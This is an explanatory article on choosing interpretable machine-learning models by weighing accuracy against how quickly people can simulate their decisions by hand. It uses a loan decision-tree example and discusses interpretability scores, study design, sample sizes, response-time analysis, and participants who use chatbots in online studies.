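# Choosing models by accuracy and by how quickly people can simulate their decisions

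## What it means to simulate a model, and why to time it

Simulating a model means working out by hand what it will output for a given input. Researchers in interpretable machine learning, which studies models that people can read and check, use "simulatability" to mean how well and how quickly people can do this. They measure it by giving someone a model and an input, asking for the output, and timing the answer. A bank, hospital or court choosing between several models can then consider these times alongside each model's accuracy.

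A loan example shows what the work involves. Suppose a bank screens applications with this invented tree:

```
Card balance above 50% of credit limit?
├─ no  → approve
└─ yes → Last missed payment under 12 months ago?
         ├─ no  → approve
         └─ yes → refuse
```

The tree has five nodes, two with questions and three with outcomes. An applicant owes $3,000 against a limit of $5,000 and last missed a payment 20 months ago. Her balance is 60% of her limit, so the answer to the first question is yes. Twenty months is more than twelve, so the answer to the second is no, and the output is "approve". Simulating the tree took one division and two comparisons. The share of the limit owed and the time since a missed payment are both ordinary quantities in lending. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) lists them among the features in a dataset from FICO, the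 credit-scoring company.

If the tree grows until every path runs through ten questions, it has 1,023 questions and 1,024 outcomes and no longer fits on a page. The applicant's file still passes through only ten questions, but the person following it has to look up ten values and take the right branch each time. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) counted the operations needed to follow a lopsided tree with two inputs, including each value lookup and each yes/no check. Reaching an outcome five levels down takes 17 operations for one pair of values, and reaching one ten levels down takes 32 for another. By the same count, the loan applicant's path through the original tree takes 8.

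### The models in question

The loan tree is a classifier, a model that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of categories. It is a decision tree, which works like a flow chart. A case starts at the top, the answer to the question at each node sends it down one branch, and the node where it stops, called a leaf, gives its category. A classifier's accuracy is the share of cases it assigns correctly. Developers usually compute accuracy on validation data, cases they held back from training, because a model can fit its training cases closely and still do badly on new ones.

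A decision set is a collection of independent if-then rules, such as "if the balance is high and the last missed payment is recent, refuse". A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the products. To classify, a person compares the total with a threshold. A generalized additive model replaces each weight with a curve, so a person reads one value off each curve and adds up the values.

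Linear models look simple on paper, and Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, notes that FICO gave interpretability as a reason for building credit models with logistic regression, a linear model whose total passes through one further formula. Working one by hand is another matter. The worksheet that Slack and colleagues gave their participants had five multiplications, a sum and a constant to add. Then came the expression 1 / (1 + 2.7^(−total)), which participants could type into a search engine, and the answer was yes if the result was 0.5 or more. (Anyone who remembers some algebra can skip that last step, since the expression reaches 0.5 exactly when the total reaches zero. The layout of a model affects the effort too.)

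### "Reasonable" time

Later studies take their definition of simulatability from Lipton. He suggested that to understand a model fully, a person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and "in reasonable time step through every calculation required to produce a prediction". Without the time limit, every model would qualify, since a person with enough time and paper could carry out the arithmetic of even a large neural network.

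Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but he argues that human cognition is so limited that the ambiguity might span only several orders of magnitude. Both of the bank's trees could fall within that range, so it does little to help the bank choose between them. Response time, the number of seconds a person takes to answer after seeing the model and the input, is more precise and puts the two-question tree and the ten-question tree on one scale.

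Timing can also put different kinds of model on one scale, which labels cannot do. Lipton argues that a deep enough tree or a long enough rule list could be less transparent than a compact neural network, though researchers often call trees and rules readable and neural networks unreadable. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, make the same point by comparing a decision set of 5,000 rules with one of 5. Recent work still uses such labels. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared sixteen methods on 216 datasets. They classed decision trees under "simulatability" and linear and additive models under "decomposability", meaning that each part makes sense on its own. The label "simulatability" therefore covers both the five-node loan tree and the 2,047-node one. Billa and colleagues hold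 that nobody can compare interpretability objectively across such different types of model, so they rank the methods mainly on predictive performance. Simulation time doesn't capture everything that people mean by interpretability, but it can be measured in seconds for both a tree and a worksheet.

Timing people is more informative than counting their mistakes when models are small enough to follow, because careful people mostly reach the right answer but differ in how long they take. Lage, Chen and colleagues told their participants to prioritize accuracy over speed. More complex decision sets generally took longer to work through, but none of the kinds of complexity they varied had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. They suspect that their instruction made the differences appear in response time instead. Slack and colleagues, whose 1,000 participants also worked through neural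 networks by hand, did find that accuracy fell as the number of operations rose. Errors therefore become informative once a model is large enough to be hard to follow.

### Three levels of evaluation

People usually simulate a model as a step toward something else, such as deciding whether to trust it, so a researcher has to decide how much of that larger task to include in the experiment. In some jobs, though, simulation is close to the final purpose. Slack and colleagues describe a defence attorney whose client has received a risk score from a model. The attorney may want to check that the score is correct by running the model on the client's details.

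*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts ways of evaluating interpretability into three levels. Application-grounded evaluation is the most demanding. The intended users do their real job with the model's help, such as doctors diagnosing patients or loan officers deciding on files, and the researcher measures how well they do. Human-grounded evaluation simplifies the task so that lay participants can stand in for experts, who are scarce and expensive. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no human participants. The researcher computes a property of the model, such as the depth of a tree, as a proxy for how readable the model is.

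Simulation belongs to the human-grounded level, and Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest it for cases where no final task is available to simplify. It is easy to score because a participant is right when her answer matches the model's output, whether or not the model is right about the world. If she says "approve" for the applicant above, she has simulated the tree correctly even if the applicant later defaults. The experimenter therefore needs no lending experts or repayment records, and can use the same test for a model of loans and a model of mushrooms. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, chose simulation for these reasons when they turned response times into a human-interpretability score. They add that any domain-specific task could replace it.

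The same answer key limits what the test can detect. Lipton retells the case of a model that assigned pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had treated asthmatic patients more aggressively, but a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have put those patients in danger. A person could simulate that model quickly and perfectly without noticing the problem, because noticing it takes medical knowledge, which a simulation test deliberately leaves out. Slack and colleagues therefore treat success at such tasks as a minimum requirement. A model that people can't run on an input shouldn't be called interpretable, but passing the test shows little more than that people can run it.

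### Simulation, verification and counterfactual questions

Experimenters ask about a model in three main ways, and the loan applicant can serve for all of them.

In simulation, sometimes called "forward simulation", the participant sees the model and the input and works out the model's output. For the applicant with the 60% balance and the payment missed 20 months ago, the output is "approve".

In verification, the participant starts with a suggested answer. A colleague has written "refuse" on the file, and the participant has to say whether the tree gives the same answer, which in this case it does not. A loan officer does the same task whenever she checks a firm expectation of her own against the model.

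In counterfactual simulation, the participant must say whether a given change to the input would change the output. If the applicant had missed a payment 6 months ago instead of 20, for example, the output would change to "refuse". Doshi-Velez and Kim describe a harder version, in which the participant is given a refusal and must find what would have to change to reverse it. The applicant who missed a payment 6 months ago could pay her balance down to $2,500, which is half her limit, or wait another six months. Such questions matter to people affected by a decision and to auditors, who may want to know whether a person of another race or sex would have got the same result.

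Lage, Chen and colleagues gave the same participants all three tasks. The models were decision sets about the food preferences and medical treatments of imaginary aliens, so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge. Counterfactual questions took roughly 9 to 21 seconds longer than simulation, depending on the experiment, and people got more of them wrong. Verification usually fell in between, which is a little surprising, since checking an answer sounds easier than producing one. But the same kinds of complexity slowed people most in every task, so the researchers conclude that future studies could use simulation alone and get the same ranking in less time, though they tested only decision sets. Earlier experimenters had used similar sets of tasks. For example, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, describe a 2011 study by Huysmans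 and colleagues that timed business students as they classified a case, verified a statement and judged whether two classifiers were equivalent.

### The choice, and the temptation of proxies

When a bank's two loan trees are nearly equal in accuracy, the obvious choice is the one people can follow more quickly. This may happen often, because most tree-building algorithms are greedy, choosing one split at a time without looking ahead, and McTavish, Zhong and colleagues (2021) say in *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* that the resulting trees are usually much more complicated than they need to be.

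The choice is harder when the larger tree is also more accurate. Suppose it is better by one percentage point and takes a loan officer 50 seconds longer to follow. Over 10,000 applications, the bank would get 100 more decisions right, but officers would spend about 139 more hours if they simulated the tree on every file. Whether the extra accuracy justifies the time depends on how much a wrong loan costs and how often anyone follows the tree by hand. Doshi-Velez and Kim give postal-code sorting as an example of a system that runs without human intervention and needs no explanation, so simulation time doesn't matter there. It may matter a great deal at a hospital bedside, while a scientist can spend hours on one model. Lipton warns against giving up predictive power too readily, because transparent models may win doctors' trust in the short term but still work against the longer-term aim of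 better health care.

Weighing simulation time against accuracy requires measuring how long people take to simulate each model, but most researchers use a proxy instead. For a tree, the usual proxies are its depth, its number of nodes, the number of features it uses, and the average number of questions on a path. A program can compute these quickly for any number of models. Lage, Ross and colleagues trained 500 trees for each of three datasets, and timing people on all of them would have required 1,500 user studies. Studies with people also cost money and usually need an ethics board's approval.

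As a result, the literature contains few human measurements. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched for papers on explainable or interpretable AI and found 18,254. Only 253 had terms in the title or abstract that suggested an evaluation with people, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, had carried one out. The true share is probably higher, because the search would miss studies whose titles and abstracts didn't use the chosen terms. Suh and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, which found that one in five included an evaluation with users.

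Doshi-Velez and Kim accept proxies but consider them most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the proxy tracks what it stands for. Skipping that step is risky because plausible proxies can disagree. For example, two loan trees might each have eight outcomes and fifteen nodes. One is balanced, and every applicant passes through three questions. The other is a chain seven questions deep, with an exit at each question, and nine applicants in ten leave at the first. The trees are equally simple by number of nodes. The balanced tree is simpler by depth, with three questions against seven, but the chain is simpler by average path, with at most 1.6 questions per applicant against three. A loan officer might get through most files faster with the chain, but she might lose that time on the remaining tenth because she has to find her place in it. The bank can't tell from the number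 of nodes or questions whether she would be faster overall.

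## Measuring response time: the score and the study

The bank can find out which of its trees is faster to follow by timing people on both and turning the times into one number per tree. Lage, Ross and colleagues call their version of that number the human-interpretability score, or HIS. It depends on a time cap that the researcher chooses. For an input x and a model M, the score is

```
HIS(x, M) = cap − mean response time    if the mean is at or below the cap
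HIS(x, M) = 0                           if the mean is above the cap
```

The mean covers everyone who worked out M's output for x. The score is therefore in seconds, and a higher score means a faster model. A model's overall score is the average over N inputs:

```
score(M) = [HIS(x1, M) + HIS(x2, M) + ... + HIS(xN, M)] / N
```

Lage and colleagues draw the inputs from the dataset itself, so common kinds of case count for more than rare ones.

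Suppose a researcher sets the cap at 60 seconds and tests three invented trees on two inputs each.

| Tree | Mean times for the two inputs | Scores | Average score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 s and 70 s | 50 and 0 | 25 | 40 s |
| B | 10 s and 200 s | 50 and 0 | 25 | 105 s |
| C | 40 s and 40 s | 20 and 20 | 20 | 40 s |

Trees A and B get the same score, although B's slow input takes nearly three times as long as A's. Once an input is past the cap, its score can't fall any further, so the cap hides very slow cases. It also distorts the ranking, because tree C scores below both A and B even though it takes as long as A on average and far less time than B.

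A higher cap solves this. With a cap of 300 seconds, A and C would tie at 260 and B would drop to 195. When the time for every input is under the cap, the average score is the cap minus the average time, so ranking models by score is the same as ranking them by average time.

Lage and colleagues describe the cap as large enough to include all legitimate answers and exclude outliers, but the formula applies it to the mean response time for an input, which a single outlier can distort. If eight people take 20 seconds each, the input scores 40. If a ninth person is interrupted and takes 400 seconds, the mean rises to 62 seconds and the score falls to 0. To limit the effect of interruptions, a researcher has to cap or remove outlying individual times before averaging.

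The choice of inputs matters as much as the cap. In the chain-shaped loan tree, nine in ten applicants leave at the first question. If the bank times its officers on eight randomly chosen applicants, there is a 43% chance that none goes past that question, which would make the chain look very fast. The bank could instead pick four applicants who leave at the first question and four who go deeper, then weight the two average times by 0.9 and 0.1. This ensures that the rarer, deeper cases are timed and counted in proportion to how often they occur.

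### Fast wrong answers

The formula does not account for whether the answers are right. A participant who clicked "approve" after two seconds on every question would give a tree 58 points out of 60. In a published review of Lage and colleagues' paper, a NeurIPS reviewer objected that a model people simulate quickly but wrongly should count as uninterpretable.

In the main experiments, Lage and colleagues report, accuracies were all above 85%. That rules out wholesale guessing, but 15% of wrong answers could still distort a comparison. Suppose careful answers take 30 seconds and are always right, while guesses take 3 seconds. With two possible outcomes, half of the guesses will be right by luck, so an error rate of 15% could mean that 30% of the answers were guesses. The mean would then be 21.9 seconds instead of 30. An 8-second error is larger than many of the differences a researcher would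 want to detect between two trees. (This is close to the worst case. Paid researchers working through a quiz probably made honest slips more often than they guessed, and a slip can take as long as a right answer.)

One remedy is to analyse response times for correct answers only. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues did this in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), the study on which Lage and colleagues closely based their own. They recruited 600 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks, and timed them as they checked the outputs of decision sets. Psychologists do this too. *The Weapons Identification Task* (2017) covers experiments in which people quickly identify weapons in pictures, and in all the published ones, researchers analysed response times for correct trials only.

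In the guessing example, this remedy would raise the mean from 21.9 to 25.2 seconds, still short of 30 because the lucky guesses stay in. The remedy works less well when the models differ a lot in difficulty. If people get 95% of answers right with one tree and 60% with another, the correct answers for the harder tree will come mostly from the easier inputs and the more able participants, so that tree's mean time would leave out much of its difficulty.

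Another remedy is to set a time limit and count the share of answers that are right within it. Slow answers and wrong answers then both count as failures, which suits jobs with a real deadline, such as a decision at a hospital bedside. The limit is hard to choose, though. With 60 seconds, people might get nearly everything right on both a five-node tree and a fifteen-node tree, so the researcher couldn't tell which is quicker. With 10 seconds, they might mostly guess on both. Percentages also don't convert into staff hours, which the bank needs to weigh a tree's extra accuracy against the extra time it takes. *Interpretable Models for Understanding Immersive Simulations* (2019) compares models by how often people were right on a forward-simulation test, which was 83% for the best model, without using time in the comparison.

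Reporting both measures avoids most of these problems. In *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017), 70 undergraduates used several kinds of rule-based model to make predictions about credit-card cases. Students answered most quickly and most accurately with models from two methods, MARS and BRS, so ranking by either measure would have put these methods first. A third method, SBRL, came next for speed, but students were less accurate with its models than with any others. Ranking by time alone would therefore have placed SBRL above methods whose models students used more slowly but more accurately.

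The bank could first require that people simulate a tree correctly at least, for example, 90% of the time, then compare the qualifying trees on speed and publish both figures. It could also combine measures in other ways, as Virgolin and colleagues did when they built a score from correctness and confidence for use in training.

Good instructions reduce the conflict between speed and correctness. Like Lage, Chen and colleagues in their later study, Narayanan and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed, and the extra difficulty again appeared mainly in the response times. They also made the suggested output correct in exactly half the questions, so that nobody could do well by always giving the same answer.

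### What participants see and do

In the experiments by Lage and colleagues, participants saw a drawing of the tree and a list of the input's feature values, and had to give the tree's prediction. The list contained only the features that appeared in the tree. A loan officer with a full application file would also have to search it for the two or three values that matter, so the response times are better for comparing trees than for forecasting working hours.

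Narayanan and colleagues started the clock when the task appeared and stopped it when the participant pressed the submit button. This time includes reading the model, finding the values, doing the steps and moving the mouse. It also depends on layout. In their pilot studies, people found the task easier when the rules were at the top of the screen and when they appeared as a set rather than as paragraphs. Narayanan and colleagues coloured input conditions blue and outputs orange for the same reason. A researcher who compares two models should present both in the same way, or the times will partly reflect differences in presentation.

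Each session in the Lage experiments began with three practice questions. Participants who answered all three correctly went straight to the quiz, and the others got three more. On Mechanical Turk, the researchers excluded anyone who failed to get a full set right. Narayanan and colleagues used a similar rule, which reduced their participants from 600 to 452. They say it filtered out the many people who were rushing through for the payment. The remaining times therefore come from people who could already do the task reasonably well, and bank officers who have never seen a decision tree would probably be slower at first.

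At the end of their study, Slack and colleagues asked participants whether they had fully tried to find the right answers, and promised to pay them either way. They also ran three pilots. In one they watched a student attempt the task and took notes, and in the others they gave a shortened study to about 40 people. Even so, an error in the final setup ended the survey early for participants who received two of the eight tree inputs for one dataset. Researchers should click through every combination of model and input before opening a study.

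Lage and colleagues used the same inputs for every model that people could simulate directly, so that one tree wouldn't seem faster to simulate only because it got easier cases. They also randomized the order of the questions for each participant, so that tiredness and practice didn't always affect the same questions.

Repeating inputs across trees carries a small risk that participants will answer from memory. Two trees that each classify 95% of mushrooms correctly as edible or poisonous must agree on at least 90% of them, so a participant who remembers a mushroom from an earlier tree can often guess the label a later tree gives it. Showing only the features each tree uses makes the mushroom harder to recognise, because another tree may use different features.

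The order in which participants see the models is harder to control. Slack and colleagues showed each participant a logistic regression, a decision tree and a neural network in random order. Lage and colleagues couldn't randomize the order because they chose each new model based on the response times for earlier ones, so all participants saw the models in the same sequence. People get faster with practice, so later models could have looked easier than they were.

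To see how large this effect might be, one person took the same quiz ten times. The mean response time differed by about 2 seconds between the first and last attempts, which was small compared with the differences between models in the experiment. This is reassuring, but it comes from a single person. That person may also have remembered the answers, which would exaggerate the effect, while someone who had already practised a lot would show too little of it.

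As a broader check, participants in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) simulated each of three models three times. Changes in time and accuracy over the three trials didn't differ significantly between the models. If all participants have to see the models in the same order, the researcher could repeat the first model at the end and compare its two sets of times.

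### Different people for each model, or the same people for all

Lage and colleagues first hoped to run their experiments on Mechanical Turk. They would have used a between-subjects design, in which each model goes to a new group of people, because it would have been hard to call the same workers back each time the procedure picked another model.

In a pilot, the researchers tested two trees, one with a medium average path length and one with a long average path length. People should have been slower to answer questions about the second. Participants were paid $2 to answer 16 questions, with a 30-second break halfway. The researchers excluded anyone who failed the practice questions or took less than 5 seconds or more than 5 minutes on any question, which left 33 people for the first tree and 24 for the second.

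| | Medium paths (33 people) | Long paths (24 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time | 31.62 s | 30.94 s |
| Mean, plus or minus one standard error | 28.61–34.63 s | 28.66–33.22 s |
| Median time | 26.86 s | 30.32 s |
| Median, plus or minus one standard error | 23.09–30.63 s | 27.47–33.17 s |

The standard error measures how much a figure would typically change if the researchers repeated the study with new people. The two ranges for the mean overlap almost completely. On average, the tree with longer paths was faster by 0.68 seconds, but the 95% margin of error on that difference is about 7 seconds either way. The medians put the trees in the opposite order, and that difference is also well within its margin of error. The pilot collected more than 900 answers from 57 people but did not establish which tree was quicker to follow.

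The standard errors imply that participants' average times had a standard deviation of about 17 seconds for the first tree and 11 for the second. Some people read and click faster than others, and in a between-subjects design this makes the difference between the models harder to measure.

More participants would have reduced the standard error, but halving it takes four times as many people. Lage and colleagues estimated that a full run of their procedure would cost around $1,000 even at the pilot's sample sizes. They left the pilot out of their results and changed the design.

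In the new within-subjects design, the same people simulated every decision tree, so if someone was slow with all of them, that slowness cancels out when the researcher compares one tree with another. The participants were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning, seven for the income dataset and nine for the mushroom dataset. They answered eight questions about each tree, and a full run had ten rounds of model selection and two closing evaluations, or 96 questions per person.

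The variation in response times fell substantially, but the differences between models still weren't statistically significant with so few people. The reviewer who raised the problem of wrong answers also doubted that such noisy results could support firm conclusions. The results did support a choice of model, even though they didn't prove that people could simulate one model faster than another.

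The design has other limitations. Machine learning researchers are used to reading decision trees, so their times may not match those of loan officers. Lage and colleagues recommend recruiting the models' intended users, partly because they should know the task better and be more patient. Patience matters because the study has 96 questions, whereas Narayanan and colleagues had kept their experiments to 10 or 12 to avoid tiring people.

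### How many people a study needs

An illustrative calculation shows how much the design matters. Suppose two trees differ by 5 seconds in true mean response time, and the standard deviation between people is 15 seconds, roughly in line with the Turk pilot. The researcher wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a two-sided test at the 5% level. For a between-subjects study, the standard formula is

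```
people per model = 2 × (standard deviation)² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (difference)²
                 = 2 × 15² × 7.85 / 5²
                 ≈ 141
```

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-curve values for a 5% significance level and 80% power. A study of two models needs about 282 people in total.

In a within-subjects study each person gives a time for both trees, and the researcher analyses the difference between them. Suppose the two times correlate at 0.8, so that people who are slow with one tree are usually slow with the other. The squared standard deviation of the difference is then 2 × 15² × (1 − 0.8) = 90, and

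```
people in all = 90 × 7.85 / 5²
              ≈ 28
```

That is a tenth as many people for the same chance of detecting the difference. The reduction depends on the correlation, which nobody knows before running a pilot. At a correlation of 0.5, the study would need about 71 people. Both formulas slightly underestimate the number of people needed when samples are small, so a careful researcher would recruit a few more than 28.

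Under the same assumptions, and allowing for the small sample, a study with nine people could reliably detect a difference of about 10 seconds, and one with seven people a difference of about 12 seconds. Either study could distinguish a small tree from a very large one, but not two trees of similar size.

Asking each person more questions can also help, much more in a within-subjects study than in a between-subjects one. In the example, a fifth of the variation remains after accounting for each person's general speed. If all of that were random variation from question to question, doubling the number of questions per tree would halve it, and 14 people would be enough instead of 28. The between-subjects study would only go from 141 people per model to 127, because most of its variation comes from differences between people. In practice the gain would be smaller, since some people find a particular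 tree unusually easy or hard, and tired participants make more mistakes.

These calculations are for comparing two models. A researcher who compares ten will see some large differences by chance alone, and so needs either more people or a second round of timing for the models that ranked highest.

### Analysing skewed times

Response times have a lower limit but no upper one, so their distribution has a long tail of slow answers. Someone who gets lost in a tree, for example, can take two minutes. *On the efficacy of procedures to normalize Ex-Gaussian distributions* (2015) notes that most researchers still analyse response times with tests that assume a symmetrical bell curve, and that even small departures from it can bias the results.

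Psychologists often take the logarithm of each time before analysing it, which reduces the influence of very slow answers. Comparing logarithms gives results as ratios, such as "people take 15% longer with this tree". Others use the median, which a few very slow answers barely affect. Both methods describe typical answers well, but the bank needs the ordinary mean to calculate staff hours. If the mean is 30 seconds, 10,000 files take 83 hours whatever the median is. The choice between mean and median can decide which tree wins, as the reversed order in the Turk pilot shows, so a researcher should make it before seeing the data. HIS uses the mean, which suits a bank counting hours but makes the score sensitive to very slow answers.

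Researchers also discard times that look too fast or too slow to be genuine, but they don't agree on the limits. *The Weapons Identification Task* lists studies of one task that set no limits, others that kept only times between 100 and 1,000 milliseconds, and others that removed times more than 2.5 or 3 standard deviations from the mean.

*Estimating the proportions and latencies of reaction time outliers* (2024) recommends removing slow times sparingly. It examined experiments in which people decide whether a string of letters is a word. False slow times seemed to be rare in these experiments, and they overlapped with genuine ones, so no cut-off could separate the two cleanly. With a typical skewed distribution, a limit of 2.5 standard deviations would remove about 3% of the answers, while a limit of 3.5 would remove about 1%, which fits the apparent rarity of false times better.

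Those decisions take about a second, so the exact figures may not apply to a 30-second task, but the advice to use extreme limits probably does. In a simulation study, a very slow answer often means that the input is hard, and removing it makes a difficult model look easier. A fixed limit will also remove more answers from the slower of two models.

*Cognitive Control Challenge Task Across the Lifespan* (2022) first dropped times under 200 milliseconds and over 60 seconds, then removed further outliers for each person separately, which took out 10 to 13% of trials on average. Because removing outliers this way can change the findings, the study repeated every analysis with a different cut-off and again with medians, and got the same pattern each time. The same precaution is useful for a bank choosing between trees, because if its preferred tree changes with the cut-off, it hasn't found a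 clear winner.

The analysis also has to account for the similarity among one person's response times. If nine people answer eight questions each, a test that treats the 72 response times as coming from 72 different people will overstate the evidence. Narayanan and colleagues subtracted each participant's mean from that participant's times when they plotted their results, which removes general differences in speed. A regression with a separate baseline for each participant and each input also removes these differences, and it accounts for some inputs being harder than others.

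### Participants who use AI tools

Participants in online studies can now give the tree and the applicant's details to a chatbot, a problem the 2018 pilot didn't have. Practice questions are a weak defence. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* (2026) explains that researchers designed attention and instruction checks to catch careless or confused people, and that language models can follow complex instructions.

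Chatbot use would tend to hide the difference between two models, because sending a screenshot to a chatbot takes about as long for a small tree as for a large one. If one participant in ten did this, a true difference of 5 seconds would shrink to 4.5, and the between-subjects study in the example above would need about 174 people per model instead of 141. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier simulation in which 10% assistance also reduced an effect by a tenth, from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations.

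How often participants use AI depends heavily on where they are recruited. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey on Mechanical Turk and on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for research. They flagged participants who repeatedly copied and pasted text or who admitted using AI, which came to 8% on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. They could not confirm individual cases, and each group had only about 50 people, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

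Sehgal and colleagues had more direct evidence. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers, all weekly users, with records of 712,930 study submissions, and found that workers had used ChatGPT to help with 1% of them. The figure excludes other chatbots, which most of these workers also used. Five percent of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. This suggests a small loss of precision for a Prolific study of a few hundred people. Data from Mechanical Turk, where Lage and colleagues ran their pilot, may be nearly worthless.

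AI assistance is also hard to detect in a simulation study, because participants answer by clicking "approve" or "refuse" and Prolific's detector covers only open-ended text. About half of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved choices, ratings or exact answers.

Response times don't reveal who used AI either. In Xu and Malkin's study, suspected AI users took a median of 606.5 seconds, compared with 372 seconds for everyone else. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and Xu and Malkin had expected suspected AI users to finish sooner. A minimum-time rule like the 5-second one in the Turk pilot would probably miss most of them.

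A related worry is that AI agents could take the whole study in place of people. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, had nine such agents complete a survey 40 times each. Every agent failed at least one check, but no single check reliably caught them all. Written answers distinguished the agents from people much better than timing and other behaviour did.

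A timed experiment may be harder for agents than a survey. *CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran four models through ten psychology experiments in a web browser, and many sessions did not finish. Some did, however, and a quiz with eight clicks per tree is less demanding than many of those experiments.

Xu and Malkin recommend asking participants not to use AI, asking them afterwards whether they did, and recording copying and pasting. They advise against blocking copying and pasting, because when they tried this on Mechanical Turk, suspected AI use fell but nearly 30% of the responses were of low quality. A simulation quiz has no open-text answers, so a researcher could also ask participants to describe in their own words how they reached one of their answers. This question should come after the timed ones so that it doesn't affect response times.

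None of this catches a participant who photographs the screen with a phone. *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour* (2026) reports an economic experiment that disabled text selection and pasting and required a comprehension test. It acknowledges that help from a second device is much harder to detect. In *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) consider live supervised sessions the most secure option, although these take far more of the researchers' time.

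A within-subjects design makes supervision practical. The 28 people in the example would spend less than four hours in total answering eight questions on each of two trees, at about 30 seconds per question. The bank could run the sessions in its own offices with its own loan officers.

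## Which features of a model slow people down

The bank can time its officers on two finished trees to learn which is faster, but the times don't show what makes the other one slow. If the bank knew the cause, it could avoid whatever slows people down most when it builds its next model. A researcher can find the cause by changing one feature of a model, keeping everything else the same, and timing people on each version.

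Studies have found conflicting effects of model size. Lage, Chen and colleagues cite one in which people simulated longer models less accurately, and three in which larger models were sometimes easier to understand. The studies used different kinds of model and gave people different tasks, so it is hard to tell why their results differ.

### New concepts, length and repetition

In their experiments on imaginary aliens, Lage and colleagues varied three features of a decision set:

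- its size, meaning the number of rules (2, 5 or 10) and the number of terms in each rule's conclusion (2 or 5)
- the number of new concepts the reader had to deal with (1, 3 or 5)
- repetition, meaning how many times the conditions that mattered for a question appeared across the rules (2 to 5)

The researchers ran six experiments, testing each feature once with rules about food and once with rules about medicines. They wrote the decision sets by hand because two sets learned from data would usually differ in several ways at once.

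Each experiment had 150 participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk and paid $3 for about 19 minutes' work. Most failed the practice questions, so the analysis covers only 52 to 70 people per experiment, or 367 of the 900 overall.

The new concepts are what psychologists call cognitive chunks, units of information that a reader handles as one piece. In a decision set, a chunk is a combination of conditions that can recur in several rules. The designer can make it explicit by defining it once and giving it a name, as in these invented loan rules:

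```
stretched = balance above 50% of limit AND missed payment under 12 months ago

stretched AND new customer         → refuse
stretched AND income above $60,000 → ask for payslips
```

Or the designer can leave it implicit and write the conditions out each time:

```
balance above 50% of limit AND missed payment under 12 months ago
    AND new customer         → refuse
balance above 50% of limit AND missed payment under 12 months ago
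    AND income above $60,000 → ask for payslips
```

Both versions make the same decision about each applicant. Lage and colleagues expected people to be faster with the named version, partly because the psychologist George Miller had argued that people can hold only about seven items in mind at once, though each item can combine several pieces of information.

The table shows how each feature affected response times, based on regressions on the times for correct answers. Each range covers the food and medicine experiments. The last column gives the effect of one addition multiplied by the range the researchers tested.

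| Change to the decision set | Effect of one addition | Effect over the range tested |
|---|---|---|
| More new concepts (1 to 5) | 5.9–6.0 s | about 24 s |
| More rules (2 to 10) | 1.0–1.2 s | 8–9 s |
| More terms in each conclusion (2 to 5) | 1.6–2.4 s | 5–7 s |
| More repetitions of the relevant conditions (2 to 5) | 0.9–1.9 s | 3–6 s |
| Leaving concepts implicit instead of naming them | n/a | 8–13 s faster |

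After correcting for the number of tests, Lage and colleagues found that the number of concepts and how they were presented had significant effects with both food and medicines. The effects of rules and terms were significant in only one of the two, and repetition had no significant effect in either. They point out that designers of decision sets have often tried to reduce the overlap between rules, which amounts to reducing repetition, although length and new concepts seem to matter more.

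New concepts may have slowed people down so much partly because of how the questions worked. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) explain in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, a longer technical report on the same experiments, that participants needed every concept in the set to reach the answer, so more concepts meant more reasoning. When a set had more rules, participants could scan for the ones that mentioned the alien's symptoms and ignore the rest. Going from two rules to ten added less than ten seconds. Much of the difference between the effects of concepts and length may therefore be that people had to use every concept but could skip many of the rules.

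The comparison between explicit and implicit concepts avoids this problem, because the logic is the same and only the wording changes. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, people were 8 to 13 seconds slower when the concepts had names. Readers have to find a named concept's definition on another line and then return to the rule, and Lage and colleagues suggest that people may prefer to read everything in one long line. They also suggest that the extra definitions may make the set harder to scan, in which case highlighting the relevant conditions might remove the disadvantage.

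At those rates, writing the conditions out in full would save the bank 22 to 36 hours over 10,000 applications. But the saving would probably shrink with practice. The researchers shuffled the terms between questions so that nobody could memorize them, whereas a loan officer would know what "stretched" meant after a few dozen files. Names that readers recognize can also help. Lage and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Schmid and colleagues in which recognizable intermediate concepts sometimes made simulation faster. They say future experiments should vary how familiar a concept is and how often the rules use it, because in theirs each named concept appeared only twice.

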